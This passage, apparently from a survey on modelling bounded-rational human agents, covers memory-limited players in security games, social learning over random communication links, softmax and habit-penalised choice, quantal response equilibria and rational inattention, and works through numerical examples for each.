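In *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games*, Liu and Halpern (2023) restricted memory instead. In each round of their game, a poacher and a ranger each pick one of several sites. If they pick different sites, the poacher has a known chance of catching a rhino, in which case he gains a point and the ranger loses one. If they pick the same site, he loses a point and she gains one.

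If four sites have rhino probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the ranger visits them 8%, 22%, 31% and 39% of the time in the Nash equilibrium. Liu and Halpern's payoffs imply that the poacher should visit them 31%, 26%, 23% and 20% of the time, so he goes to the poorest site most often. Few people would arrive at that by intuition. A common alternative is probability matching, in which someone visits sites in proportion to the chance of a rhino, here 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time.

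The simulated players are probabilistic finite automata, machines that can move at random between a fixed number of internal states. The poacher's memory holds M records of where the ranger went. Once it is full, he replaces a random record with the latest one. He treats the recorded frequencies as the ranger's strategy and goes to the site with the highest expected payoff. This is a limited form of fictitious play, in which players respond to the full record of their opponents' past actions. The automaton does not learn values from rewards, so this isn't reinforcement learning, but a modeller could restrict a learning agent's observations in the same way.

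With M = 1,000, the poacher plays close to the equilibrium, but with M = 10 he is much closer to probability matching. He still picks the best site every time, given what he remembers, but his estimates change a lot from round to round. Suppose M = 2 and he remembers one ranger visit to each of the two richest sites. He expects to meet her half the time at either, which makes them worth −0.1 and −0.2, so he goes to the site with a rhino probability of 0.4. As soon as he forgets her visit to the richest site, he goes there instead. Over many rounds, he spreads his visits across the sites and goes to the richer ones more often.

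To see how people play, Liu and Halpern recruited 94 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each played two 100-round games as the poacher against an automated ranger with M = 100, and was paid $1 plus 10 cents a point. The researchers sorted the players into three groups based on the last 25 rounds. Some visited all sites equally or stuck to one, perhaps to finish quickly. Most of the rest matched probabilities, and their play was most like that of an automaton with M = 2 that gave double weight to being caught. The third group chose as if the ranger were matching probabilities, and their play was most like that of an automaton with M = 10 and no extra weight.

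The automata matched how often people visited each site much better than they matched people's moves from one round to the next. People returned to the same site 49% of the time after catching a rhino and 35% of the time after the ranger caught them. The M = 2 automaton returned 87% of the time after catching a rhino but never after the ranger caught it, because one capture is counted twice and fills its whole memory. The automaton might be adequate for forecasting how many poachers visit each site, but it would be a poor predictor of where a particular poacher will go tomorrow.

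In simulations with the four sites above and M = 1,000 for both players, giving double weight to being caught also raised the poacher's average score from 0.098 to 0.165 per round, because he abandoned guarded sites sooner. Behaviour that looks like an overreaction can therefore be useful against an opponent who adapts.

### Communication that depends on chance

So far the agents have learned only from their own observations. To add random communication, the modeller starts with a network of who could hear from whom. In each round, the link from agent j to agent i is active with probability p, independently of other links and earlier rounds. Agent i then observes its own surroundings and the messages on its active links.

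In a group of ten where each agent hears from each of the other nine independently with probability p, an agent hears nothing in a given round with probability (1 − p)⁹. At p = 0.1, it hears nothing in about 39% of rounds and hears from 0.9 others on average. At p = 0.3, it hears nothing in about 4% of rounds and hears from 2.7 others on average. These figures assume that the links are redrawn every round. If the modeller draws them only once, the average number of messages at p = 0.1 stays the same, but on average about 39% of agents hear nothing for the entire simulation.

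The update depends on what a message contains, which may be an action. If a colleague takes the back road on 70% of jammed evenings and 40% of clear ones, seeing him do so raises the driver's belief in a jam from 20% to 30%. If a second colleague does the same, her belief rises to 43%, provided he decided independently. If he followed the first, it should stay at 30%, and she may be unable to tell which happened.

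A message may also include a payoff. The receiver can then update the value of an action she did not take:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α_obs [ r_observed − Q(a) ]

*Effects of described demonstrator ability on brain and behavior* (2025) fits a model of this kind to data from people who watched someone else choose and saw the result. The model has a separate learning rate, α_obs, for what they observed. One model in *The Neural Basis of Following Advice* (2011) adds a bonus to the outcomes of recommended options. Being able to learn about payoffs without trying the options themselves can also make people less willing to experiment, and economic theory predicts that they will leave the exploring to others. Several experiments have found less exploration in groups, but according to *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (2026) the evidence is mixed.

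Finally, the message may be an estimate, which the receiver averages with her own. Frongillo and colleagues use the rule

Yᵢ(t) = Aᵢ Mᵢ(t) + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ Yⱼ(t−1)

where Mᵢ is the agent's new measurement, Yⱼ(t−1) is neighbour j's last estimate, and the weights Aᵢ and Pᵢⱼ add up to 1. With random links, the modeller must decide what happens to the weight of a missing message. A driver measures a trip of 30 minutes and gives this a weight of 0.5, with 0.25 for each of two colleagues. If they report 40 and 44, her estimate is 36. If the second report never arrives, she can rescale the remaining weights and get 33.3. A program that enters the missing report as zero would give her 25, which is lower than anything she saw or heard.

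Random matching resembles random links, but each agent hears from one randomly chosen partner per round, so it always receives a message. Random links with p = 1/9 also give an agent in a group of ten one message per round on average, but in 35% of rounds the agent receives none. *Social Learning under Randomized Collaborations* (2022) proves that agents who hear one random neighbour at a time eventually learn at the same rate as agents who hear all their neighbours. This result concerns the long run, so it may not apply to a traffic jam that lasts only an hour.

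In a fixed network the same people always hear from each other, so any randomness comes from how the modeller drew the network. When messages can be lost, links that people try to use fail at random, and a sender who knows this may repeat a message. Learned signalling adds a sender who chooses what to say. In *The Algorithmic Advantage* by Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), an adviser learns by reinforcement which messages bring it higher rewards, while the decision-maker who receives them always responds as well as possible. When their interests agree, the adviser learns to send informative messages even if it started with meaningless ones. When their interests conflict, the meanings of the messages keep cycling, but the messages remain highly informative. A traffic planner who models drivers' gossip as lost messages would leave out how drivers' motives affect what they say.

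### Why hearing less can help a group

More communication does not always make a group better informed. Salge and Polani (2014), in *Don't Believe Everything You Hear; Preserving Relevant Information by Discarding Social Information*, simulated ten agents searching ten locations for a treasure. Every agent could see where others went, but not what they found. The agents updated their beliefs about each location by naive Bayes, not reinforcement learning, and so treated every observed visit as independent evidence.

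An agent acting alone found the treasure on 18% of its turns. When it was the only agent that could watch the other nine, it succeeded on about 30%. When all ten watched each other and the treasure never moved, success reached 99%, because after the first discovery everyone followed. Salge and Polani then gave the treasure a 1% chance of moving each turn and had the agents account for this in their beliefs. With everyone watching everyone, success fell to 10%, no better than chance, because the whole group kept returning to the same place.

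Each agent then saw each action with probability p. The success rate was 18% at p = 0, peaked at about 32% around p = 0.3, and fell to about 10% at p = 0.5 and above.

The collapse happens partly because the agents count copied decisions as separate discoveries. A lone searcher is at the treasure on 18% of its turns and at each wrong location on about 9%, so one observed visit roughly doubles the odds that the treasure is there. An agent that has just found a location empty gives it a probability of only 0.001, to allow for the chance that the treasure has since moved there. But if it then sees all nine other agents go to that location, it multiplies the odds by about 500, and the probability rises to about one in three. No other location is nearly as probable, so the agent returns to the place it has just found empty. At p = 0.3, so many messages are missing that it sees fewer than three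 of those visits on average, so the probability stays below 1% and it looks elsewhere.

The 30% figure is specific to this model, as Salge and Polani acknowledge. Palasek (2014), in *Non-Cooperativity in Bayesian Social Learning*, changed several details, used 15 agents, and found that the best probability for the group was 0.196. In both models, an agent at the group's optimum would see about 2.7 of the others' actions if each acted once. That may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the number of people someone hears from could matter more than the percentage.

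Palasek also disputed whether people would stay at the optimum. Salge and Polani found that an agent who watched more or less than the other agents' 30% did worse, so nobody had a reason to change. In Palasek's version, an agent gains by watching more than the rest, because its own choices barely affect how much the group herds. Everyone has the same incentive, so the group settles at about 0.34 by his fitted curve, above the 0.196 that would be best for all. The two models differ in too many ways to tell which change reversed the result. The disagreement shows why modellers need to know whether p describes a poor phone connection or people's own decisions about how much to listen. If it describes decisions, the model should determine p instead of taking it as a fixed input.

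How agents use information from others also matters. In Taylor-Davies's simulations, some foragers adjusted their beliefs after hearing another forager's best guess, while others copied an action. In simple environments where no forager could perceive much, those who updated their beliefs died sooner than those who ignored others, because a wrong guess also distorted their later decisions, whereas copying a wrong action affected only the current mushroom. Social information helped most when foragers had a moderate ability to perceive features, because foragers who perceived very little gave advice too poor to use, and those who perceived a lot hardly needed advice.

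### Network structure and large populations

Even without herding, there is a limit to how fast the slowest learner in a network can learn when agents learn from each other's actions. *The Social Learning Barrier* (2025) proves that this limit holds however large the network is and whatever strategies the agents use. Some agents can learn much faster than they would alone, but only if others learn more slowly.

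Whether more connections help also depends on how people copy. In the simulations in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016), networks that spread information quickly did better when people followed the majority. Slower networks did better when people copied the most successful member they could see, because in a fast network this kind of copying made everyone settle too soon on the same decent solution. Looking at only a few others helped in complex tasks because it also kept groups from settling too soon.

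These simulations have a built-in copying rule, but agents can also learn to copy. In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning* (2022), 100 agents, each with three randomly selected neighbours, started out choosing at random and learned to copy during training. They were rewarded only for their own results.

Dubova, Moskvichev and Goldstone (2020), in *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures*, had ten Q-learning agents develop a code of four signals. A speaker sent a signal to a listener, and both earned a reward if they chose the same action. When every agent could meet every other, or when links were random, the agents settled on almost the same code. In a ring, where each agent met only two neighbours, they formed local dialects. Agents in the ring also earned the highest rewards, so a modeller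 who looked only at rewards would not have noticed that the group had no common language.

Dubova and colleagues' agents behaved only partly like people. In a 2015 experiment by Centola and Baronchelli, human groups that had to agree on names reached a common one when anyone could meet anyone, and formed local conventions in a ring. Human groups with random links also kept local conventions, but Dubova and colleagues' agents did not. Among Weng and Lee's agents, cooperation held up better on the grid than on a different kind of random network with the same average number of neighbours, where it disappeared.

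A simulated city may need a million agents, which makes tracking every pair impractical. Mean-field models instead let each agent respond to the distribution of everyone else's states, such as the share of drivers on each road. In *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games and Control*, Benjamin (2025) let such agents communicate with neighbours in a network and adopt one another's policies. These agents learned faster than agents without communication, and under certain conditions faster than a population with one central learner. They also coped better with unexpected shocks.

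Benjamin developed his method to control systems such as robot swarms, and it suits them better than it suits simulated people. One driver can tell another which road she took and how long it took her, but she can't explain her complete rule for responding to every traffic condition. A simulated population that exchanges whole policies would probably adapt to roadworks faster than a real city's drivers.

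### Experiments on learning from other people

Several experiments fit reinforcement-learning models to people who can see what others choose. A common form, also given in *A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making* (2023), mixes a person's own preference with a tendency to copy:

P(a) = (1 − σ) · P_own(a) + σ · n_a^θ / Σ_b n_b^θ

P_own is the softmax probability of choosing an action based on the person's own learned values, and nₐ is the number of others who chose action a. The copying weight σ sets how much others' choices influence the person. The exponent θ sets how strongly people favour the majority. At θ = 1, they copy an action in proportion to its popularity, and above 1 they favour the majority more than proportionally.

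*Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (Toyokawa and colleagues, 2022) used this model to study a trap in individual learning. Someone who gets a bad result from a risky option tends to avoid it, and so never finds out that it pays more on average. In the experiment, 185 people made repeated choices alone and 400 in groups of two to eight, where they could see the others' choices but not their earnings. Across four tasks, the average σ was between 0.08 and 0.12, so people relied mostly on their own experience, and the average θ was between 1.4 and 1.8, so they gave the majority extra weight when they did copy. The model with a copying term in the choice rule fitted the groups better than a model without social learning or one in which others' choices changed the learned values.

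Even such weak copying can bring people back to the risky option after they have almost given up on it. Suppose someone would choose it only 2% of the time, and four others choose the safe option while one chooses the risky one. With σ = 0.08 and θ = 1.4, the copying term gives the risky option 13%, which raises her overall probability of choosing it to 2.8%. She occasionally tries it again, and if it goes well, the next person may copy her. Once most of the group has switched, the extra weight on the majority keeps them there. Simulations with the fitted values predicted that people would take more risks in groups than alone, especially in the tasks where the risky option was better.

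However, the copying weight can change with experience. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, ran six experiments with 1,941 people to test whether they learn how much to trust others. In the first, 285 participants chose between coloured squares and saw what others had picked. For some, the majority usually chose the better option, and for the rest, the minority did. When everyone then chose between two new colours, 92% of those who had seen a reliable majority followed the majority on their first choice, compared with 30% of the others.

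Schultner and colleagues explain this with a model that treats an option's popularity as one more feature, like its colour, whose weight rises or falls with the rewards that follow. The model predicted choices better than models with fixed copying rules, including on data not used to fit it. A stand-in agent with a constant σ would miss this change and keep relying on its neighbours even after they had misled it for weeks.

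None of these experiments tests chance communication. Participants either saw the others' choices or decided for themselves whether to look, so the results can be used to estimate σ but not p. The two are easy to confuse because a person who sees others' choices in every round and gives them a weight of 0.1 will, on average, be influenced about as much as someone who sees them in 30% of rounds and gives them a weight of 0.33. To separate the two, an experimenter could hide the others' choices in a random but known share of rounds and check whether people who see them less often give them more weight.

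## Choice errors, habits and prior beliefs

Someone with all the information she needs may still choose the second-best option by mistake or out of habit, and one formula can represent both causes.

### From expected utility to softmax choice

An office worker can have lunch at a noodle bar worth 10 to her, a café worth 9 or a canteen worth 5. An optimal controller would go to the noodle bar every day. To allow for mistakes, a modeller can have the agent maximise its expected utility plus a bonus for being unpredictable:

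F(π) = Σₐ π(a)U(a) + λH(π), where H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a)

H is the entropy of the policy. With natural logarithms, it is 0 if she always goes to the same place and log 3, about 1.10, if she picks each place a third of the time. The number λ sets how much utility a unit of entropy is worth. Entropy adds utility because singling out one option takes effort and a looser choice saves some of it, not because she enjoys being unpredictable.

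The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation needs a multiplier μ for that constraint. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(a) is zero:

U(a) − λ[log π(a) + 1] − μ = 0

Solving for π(a) and rescaling gives the softmax rule:

π(a) = exp(U(a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(U(b)/λ)

At λ = 1, she goes to the noodle bar with probability 0.73, the café with 0.27 and the canteen with 0.005. This policy gives F = 10.32, compared with 10 for always choosing the noodle bar and 9.10 for choosing at random.

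Under softmax, mistakes that lose more utility are rarer. The odds between two options depend only on the gap between their utilities, so a gap of 1 gives odds of 2.7 to 1 and a gap of 5 gives odds of 148 to 1. An older rule, from the psychologist Duncan Luce, makes each option's probability proportional to its utility, so she would go to the canteen 21% of the time. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, point out that Luce's rule fails for negative payoffs and that adding a constant to every payoff changes its predictions. Adding 100 to the utility of all three lunches would make her almost indifferent under Luce's rule but would leave the softmax probabilities unchanged.

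*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions another justification for softmax, the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose a modeller knows only that her lunches are worth 9.71 on average. Many policies have that average, and softmax is the most random of them, so it adds the fewest assumptions. This is a good reason to use softmax when little else is known, but it is not evidence that people err in this way.

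### Adding a habit

When effort is very costly, a softmax agent picks at random. People are more likely to do what they usually do. To represent this, the modeller gives the agent a prior policy q(a) and penalises departures from it, measured by the KL divergence:

KL(π‖q) = Σₐ π(a) log[π(a)/q(a)]

The divergence is zero when π equals q. For a uniform prior over n actions it equals log n − H(π), so penalising it has the same effect as rewarding entropy. The agent now maximises Σₐ π(a)U(a) − λKL(π‖q), and the derivative condition becomes

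U(a) − λ[log(π(a)/q(a)) + 1] − μ = 0

which gives

π(a) = q(a) exp(U(a)/λ) / Σ_b q(b) exp(U(b)/λ)

If the office worker's habit is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), she goes to the noodle bar with probability 0.47, the café with 0.52 and the canteen with 0.003. The café is now her most likely choice, although she still values the noodle bar more, because her 3 to 1 habit in favour of the café outweighs the 2.7 to 1 advantage that the noodle bar gets from its higher utility. If λ fell below 0.91, the noodle bar would again be her most likely choice.

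| λ | Uniform prior | Prior (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.005 | 0.47, 0.52, 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.40, 0.36, 0.24 | 0.23, 0.63, 0.14 |
| Very large | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 |

As λ approaches 0, even a small advantage in utility outweighs any habit, and the agent becomes an optimal controller, except that it never takes an action with a prior probability of zero, whatever the value of λ. As λ approaches infinity, every exponential approaches 1 and the agent follows its prior. Evans and Ganesh suggest that the prior could come from sources such as a bias towards certain actions, a rule of thumb or an average of past decisions, and they allow it to change as the agent learns.

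At λ = 1, each lunch place has the same value after the penalty. The noodle bar is worth 10 − 0.86, the café 9 + 0.14 and the canteen 5 + 4.14, all equal to 9.14, so she gains nothing by shifting probability from one to another. This common value is λ log Σ_b q(b) exp(U(b)/λ). To extend the rule to decisions with later consequences, reinforcement learning replaces U(a) with Q(s,a), and this expression becomes the value of the state. The agent then takes into account the effort it will need later as well as now.

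Evans and Ganesh build the penalty into the reward at every step, so existing training algorithms need little change. In their formula, the penalty for taking action a in state s is λπ(a|s) log[π(a|s)/q(a|s)]. Training already averages over actions according to their probabilities, so this formula weights the log ratio by π(a|s) twice. An agent trained on exactly that formula would learn somewhat different probabilities from the ones derived here.

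### A search that gives the same choices

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a search that produces the KL-penalised probabilities without calculating the effort of thinking, so it avoids Simon's objection to weighing up that effort. The agent draws an option at random from its prior and accepts it with probability exp((U(a) − U\*)/λ), where U\* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again.

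The café comes to the office worker's mind 60% of the time, and she accepts it 37% of the time. The noodle bar comes to mind 20% of the time, and she always accepts it. She considers 2.4 places on average, and her choice probabilities are exactly 0.47 for the noodle bar, 0.52 for the café and 0.003 for the remaining option. At λ = 0.2 she is fussier and considers 4.9 places on average. The search resembles satisficing with a randomly varying standard, but she has to know that the best lunch is worth 10 before she has found it.

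Ortega and colleagues also derive the logarithm in the penalty. They assume that the penalty for narrowing down a set of options depends only on the chance that a random draw lands in the narrower set, that it is larger for rarer targets, and that it adds up over successive steps. Only a logarithm meets all three conditions, so the penalty for the search is proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws. But if each draw takes a person the same time and effort, her total effort should rise in proportion to the number of draws, which grows much faster than its logarithm. The KL penalty is therefore a convenient assumption about mental effort.

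### Two players who make mistakes

In a game, the utility of an action depends on what the other players do. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended noisy choice to this case. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player responds to the others' actual choice frequencies using a noisy rule such as softmax. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium exists, and that with softmax errors it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors vanish.

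Suppose the office worker wants to have lunch with a colleague who prefers the café, and they cannot contact each other. If they end up at the same place, the one who prefers it receives 6 and the other receives 2; otherwise both receive 0. Each can insist on their own favourite or give way. If p is the probability that the other person gives way, insisting yields 6p on average and giving way yields 2(1 − p). In the symmetric Nash equilibrium these are equal, so p = 0.25.

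Both players now choose by softmax with λ = 2.5. At p = 0.25, insisting and giving way yield the same payoff, so each player would give way half the time. At that rate, however, insisting yields 3 and giving way yields 1, so p should fall to 0.31. Repeating the calculation gives smaller and smaller swings until p settles at about 0.39. There, insisting yields 2.34 and giving way yields 1.22, and softmax with those payoffs gives a 39% chance of giving way. Goeree and colleagues report an experiment by Cooper and colleagues with these payoffs, in which people gave way 37% of the time.

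Goeree and colleagues used the same λ for a Prisoner's Dilemma from the same group of experimenters. (Their λ is the inverse of the one used here, as is common in game theory.) Two cooperators each received 8, two defectors each received 3.5, and a lone defector received 10 while the other player received nothing. The equilibrium predicts about 22% cooperation, and the Nash equilibrium predicts none. People cooperated 20–25% of the time. The match is encouraging, but they warn that a λ that suits one experiment may not suit another with different people or payments.

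Larger groups provide a better test, because the two equilibria predict opposite trends. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone in a group receives a benefit if at least one person pays a cost. With a benefit of 0.8 and a cost of 0.2, the Nash equilibrium, which leaves out errors, predicts that the chance of nobody volunteering rises from 12.5% in a group of three to 22% in a group of twelve. In a laboratory experiment, groups without a volunteer instead became steadily rarer as group size increased over the same range. The quantal response equilibrium predicts this decline because each person has some chance of volunteering by mistake, so a large group will almost certainly include a volunteer.

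A quantal response equilibrium assumes that players know how often others make mistakes, which is plausible after many rounds but not in the first. Evans and Ganesh note that their learning agents approximate this equilibrium if they all have the same λ and a uniform prior. With different priors or values of λ, the same training can produce other behaviour.

### When a model can fit anything

Softmax choice also follows from random changes in utility. Suppose the office worker's liking for each place goes up or down a little each day, and she goes to the place she likes most that day. If the changes are drawn independently from the bell-shaped extreme-value distribution, her choices follow softmax exactly. Other distributions give other choice rules.

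Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that a quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any behaviour in any single game, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen and the modeller has enough freedom to choose the distributions of the random changes to payoffs. This holds even if the changes average zero and are independent across actions. Goeree and colleagues explain how, using an example with two actions that pay 1 and 2. If the worse action's payoff rises by 2 with probability 0.9 and falls by 18 otherwise, the changes average zero, but the player chooses the worse action 90% of the time.

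Goeree and colleagues reply that researchers nearly always assume that the changes are independent and have the same distribution for every action. Equally good actions are then equally likely to be chosen, and a better action is always more likely to be chosen than a worse one. In the lunch game, this limits p to between 0.25 and 0.5, whatever the distribution. Haile and colleagues accept that such assumptions make the theory testable, though the assumptions may rule out little in a simple game. They recommend testing whether one set of assumptions holds across related games. The theory has failed such tests. Haile and colleagues report that in an asymmetric version of matching pennies, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey had to reject the theory when it assumed identically distributed errors, and could fit the data only after adding risk aversion.

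The critique is stronger for habits, because a modeller can match any set of choice frequencies π(a) by making the prior q(a) proportional to π(a) exp(−U(a)/λ). If the office worker went to the canteen nine days out of ten, a strong enough prior for the canteen would fit her choices perfectly without explaining them. The model is testable only if the modeller estimates the prior from other evidence, such as her earlier choices, and keeps it fixed when the utilities change.

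### Habits when actions have an order

Prices and quantities have a natural order, but KL divergence does not take it into account. Suppose someone has always contributed exactly 20 tokens to a common fund, so her prior gives 20 a probability of 1. The KL penalty for moving to either 21 or 40 is infinite, because both have a prior probability of zero. If the modeller instead spread 1% of the prior evenly over the other 40 possible contributions, the penalty would be 8.3λ for either move, so a change of one token would still be as hard as a change of twenty.

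Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, propose using the Wasserstein distance instead. It treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other:

W(π,q) = min over T of Σᵢⱼ |i − j| Tᵢⱼ

The plan T specifies how much probability to move from each action i to each action j to turn q into π. The distance from 20 to 21 is now 1, and the distance from 20 to 40 is 20. A policy that splits its probability equally between 20 and 30 is at a distance of 5 from the default. The modeller can also make some steps longer than others, for example when switching from buying to selling requires a person to see the situation differently.

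To motivate the idea, Evans and colleagues reanalysed data from a public-goods game that other researchers had run with people. In each of 20 rounds, each member of a group of four received 40 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally, so each token contributed returned 0.4 to every member. Contributing a token therefore costs the giver 0.6 but raises the group's total by 0.6. If everyone contributes everything, each ends the round with 64 tokens, but a selfish player does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

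Contributions drifted towards zero over the 20 rounds, but most changed by less than 5 tokens from one round to the next. Increases were about as common as decreases, so the small changes were not just a slow approach to the selfish choice. Evans and colleagues compared the penalties under three priors. Entropy was the same under all three because it does not depend on the prior. KL divergence was usually infinite when the prior was a person's earlier behaviour or the selfish choice, and a version with small probabilities added grew very quickly in the early rounds. The Wasserstein distance stayed finite and changed smoothly.

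Evans and colleagues measured distances on human data and did not train an agent, so the results do not show that a Wasserstein penalty produces humanlike play. Some of the smoothness also comes from how they defined a person's policy in each round. They used the average of her contributions so far, which changes slowly even when her behaviour changes abruptly. Someone who contributed nothing for nine rounds and then gave all 40 tokens would raise her average by only 4 tokens.

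A trained agent might not move in small steps. For a selfish player who looks one round ahead from a default of 20, each token withheld gains 0.6 and carries a penalty of λ. She drops straight to zero if λ is below 0.6 and stays at 20 if it is above. Evans and colleagues also allow squared distances, which would work better here. The penalty for withholding d tokens is then λd², so she does best by withholding 0.3/λ tokens, or 3 at λ = 0.1. If her default follows her contributions, she approaches zero gradually. People often raised their contributions, but she never would unless the model also included random errors, concern for others or learning from payoffs, which a later section covers.

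### Is human variability random?

Softmax treats any variation in choices that the utilities and the prior don't explain as random. Some of that variation may instead follow a pattern too complex for the model to capture. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, looked for such patterns with neural networks, which can represent far more complicated rules than softmax.

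Luo and colleagues combined earlier data from the Horizon Task, covering 1,392 people and about 1.27 million trials. In each game, a person plays two slot machines, one of which pays more on average. The experimenter dictates the first four plays to control how much each person knows about the machines. The person then has either one free choice or six. Exploring is pointless with only one choice left, but with six, trying the machine that looks worse may lead to higher winnings later. They therefore compared people's first free choices in the two kinds of game.

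The baseline was a softmax model with three parameters: a bonus for the machine the person knew less about, a preference for the left or right side, and a noise level that corresponds to λ. The fitted noise was higher when people had six choices left. If this extra noise were a hidden pattern, the networks should have found it and predicted the longer games almost as well as the shorter ones. The table gives the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly in games it had not been fitted to.

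| Model | One choice left | Six choices left |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, same parameters for everyone | 80.7 | 73.2 |
| Softmax, separate parameters for each person | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Neural networks, not told who was playing | 81.1 | 73.1 |
| Neural networks, told who was playing | 81.9 | 75.9 |

Every model was worse at predicting people's choices in the longer games. The gap appeared in people's first game, so it did not come only from practice or a change of strategy. It also remained when the networks could carry information over from earlier games. Within the longer games, choices became easier to predict as the end approached, which suggests that people vary their choices more when they have more to gain from exploring.

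The networks that were not given the player's identity hardly improved on softmax with a single set of parameters, so in this task softmax predicted a population's choices about as well as much more flexible models. Including the player's identity improved predictions by two or three percentage points in the longer games. This shows that people have individual patterns that softmax does not capture.

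The networks could find patterns only in the data the experimenters had recorded. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that gaze, fidgeting, attention or boredom might explain some of the remaining variation, and that the gap alone does not prove true randomness, so their title is stronger than their evidence. This may not matter much for a simulation, because a modeller who leaves out boredom has to treat any effect it has on choices as random anyway.

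The results are evidence against giving an agent one fixed λ. People's choices were noisier when exploring was more useful, so a stand-in agent should have a higher λ early in a long task and a lower one near the end. Even then, λ should stay well above zero, unlike a controller's exploration rate, because people were less predictable on the last of six choices than in games with only one choice.

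### Systematic errors

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object to softmax models in general ("Boltzmann distribution" is the physicists' name for softmax). They focus on systems that learn what people want from their feedback, which commonly assume that people's mistakes are noisy but unbiased. Lindner and El-Assady argue that a realistic model has to be personal, contextual and dynamic. For example, an expert can demonstrate a task that a novice can only judge, a doctor may check an AI system's information more carefully than a smartphone user would, and anyone's energy and motivation can change during a session.

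This position paper has no new data and consists largely of research questions. Lindner and El-Assady concede the main argument against their view, that simple models of people make learning tractable. A modeller can answer part of their objection while keeping the formula, by letting λ and q differ between people and situations and change over time. But that requires data on how λ and q vary, and with enough freedom the model could again fit any behaviour.

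A more specific problem is that softmax models treat mistakes as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by a longer route four days in a row. A softmax model given the travel time of each route still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because earlier choices do not affect its prediction. Most people would expect her to take the longer route again.

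Laidlaw and Dragan's solution is to apply softmax to whole policies instead of single choices:

P(π) ∝ exp(J(π)/λ)

The model assumes that each person keeps one policy π, and that policies with higher expected return J(π) are more common. It starts with this distribution over policies and uses Bayes' rule to update it from the person's observed actions.

In a simplified version of the lunch example, the usual place is the noodle bar for 73% of office workers, the café for 27% and the canteen for 0.5%. Workers go to their usual place 90% of the time and to each of the other two 5% of the time. If a worker goes to the café on Monday, Bayes' rule gives a 79% chance that she will go there on Tuesday, whereas ordinary softmax would still give 27%.

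Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, neither ordinary softmax nor an optimal controller predicted a player's next action better than random guessing. The policy version did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other people, although its only human data were the current player's actions in a game lasting less than three minutes. However, it must be given the player's goal, and it assumes that most people play fairly well.

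These results seem to conflict with those of Luo and colleagues, who found that softmax did almost as well as neural networks. Differences between the tasks probably explain this. In the Horizon Task, the better machine is on a random side in each game, so players have little opportunity to form a useful habit. In Overcooked, players repeatedly return to the same spot and have several reasonable ways to continue, and each player tends to settle on one. Laidlaw and Dragan's softmax model also had no parameters fitted to human play, while the Horizon Task baseline had three.

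A prior based on a person's own past choices can capture some of the same consistency. If the office worker's recent lunches have given her a prior of (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), the KL-penalised rule at λ = 1 predicts that she will choose the café 87% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes other adaptations that researchers have made in response to such criticism, so they have modified softmax more often than they have abandoned it.

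Whether a modeller needs these changes depends on what the simulation is for. If 1,000 office workers choose independently by softmax, about 270 go to the café each day. If each worker always goes to the same place instead, the café is just as full, but with the same 270 people every day. A simulation of lunchtime queues could use either model. In a simulation of household savings, independent mistakes would cost everyone about the same over a year, while fixed habits would leave most people with no loss and a minority with a large one.

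## The cost of paying attention

Every evening, a driver passes a sign that shows whether the highway is clear or jammed. Reading it takes a little effort, and she may not bother if the highway is nearly always clear. In the theory of rational inattention, she chooses both how closely to read the sign and which road to take. Christopher Sims introduced the theory to economics in 2003. He measured the cost of attention by mutual information, which captures how much a person's actions depend on what she observes.

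### Paying for information

A rationally inattentive agent maximises

E[U(o,a)] − λ I(O;A)

where U(o,a) is the utility of action a after observation o, and λ is the price of one unit of mutual information:

I(O;A) = Σₒ p(o) Σₐ π(a|o) log[π(a|o)/p(a)]

Here p(o) is how often each observation occurs, and p(a) is how often the agent takes each action, averaged across everything it observes. If the driver takes the same road whatever the sign shows, I is zero. If the sign shows "clear" half the time and she always follows it, I is log 2, which is about 0.69 nats, or one bit.

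The inner sum is the KL divergence between the agent's behaviour after one observation and its average behaviour, p. This average serves as the default, whereas the habits in the KL-penalised models came from outside the agent. An agent that could pick any default would pick p, because the average KL penalty for a fixed default q is I(O;A) + KL(p‖q), and the second term is zero only when q equals p.

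The best policy has the same form as before, with p(a) in place of the fixed default:

π(a|o) = p(a) exp(U(o,a)/λ) / Σ_b p(b) exp(U(o,b)/λ)

But p(a) is an average of this policy, so the agent has to find both together. A standard method starts with a guess for p(a), computes the policy, averages it to get a new p(a), and repeats until neither changes.

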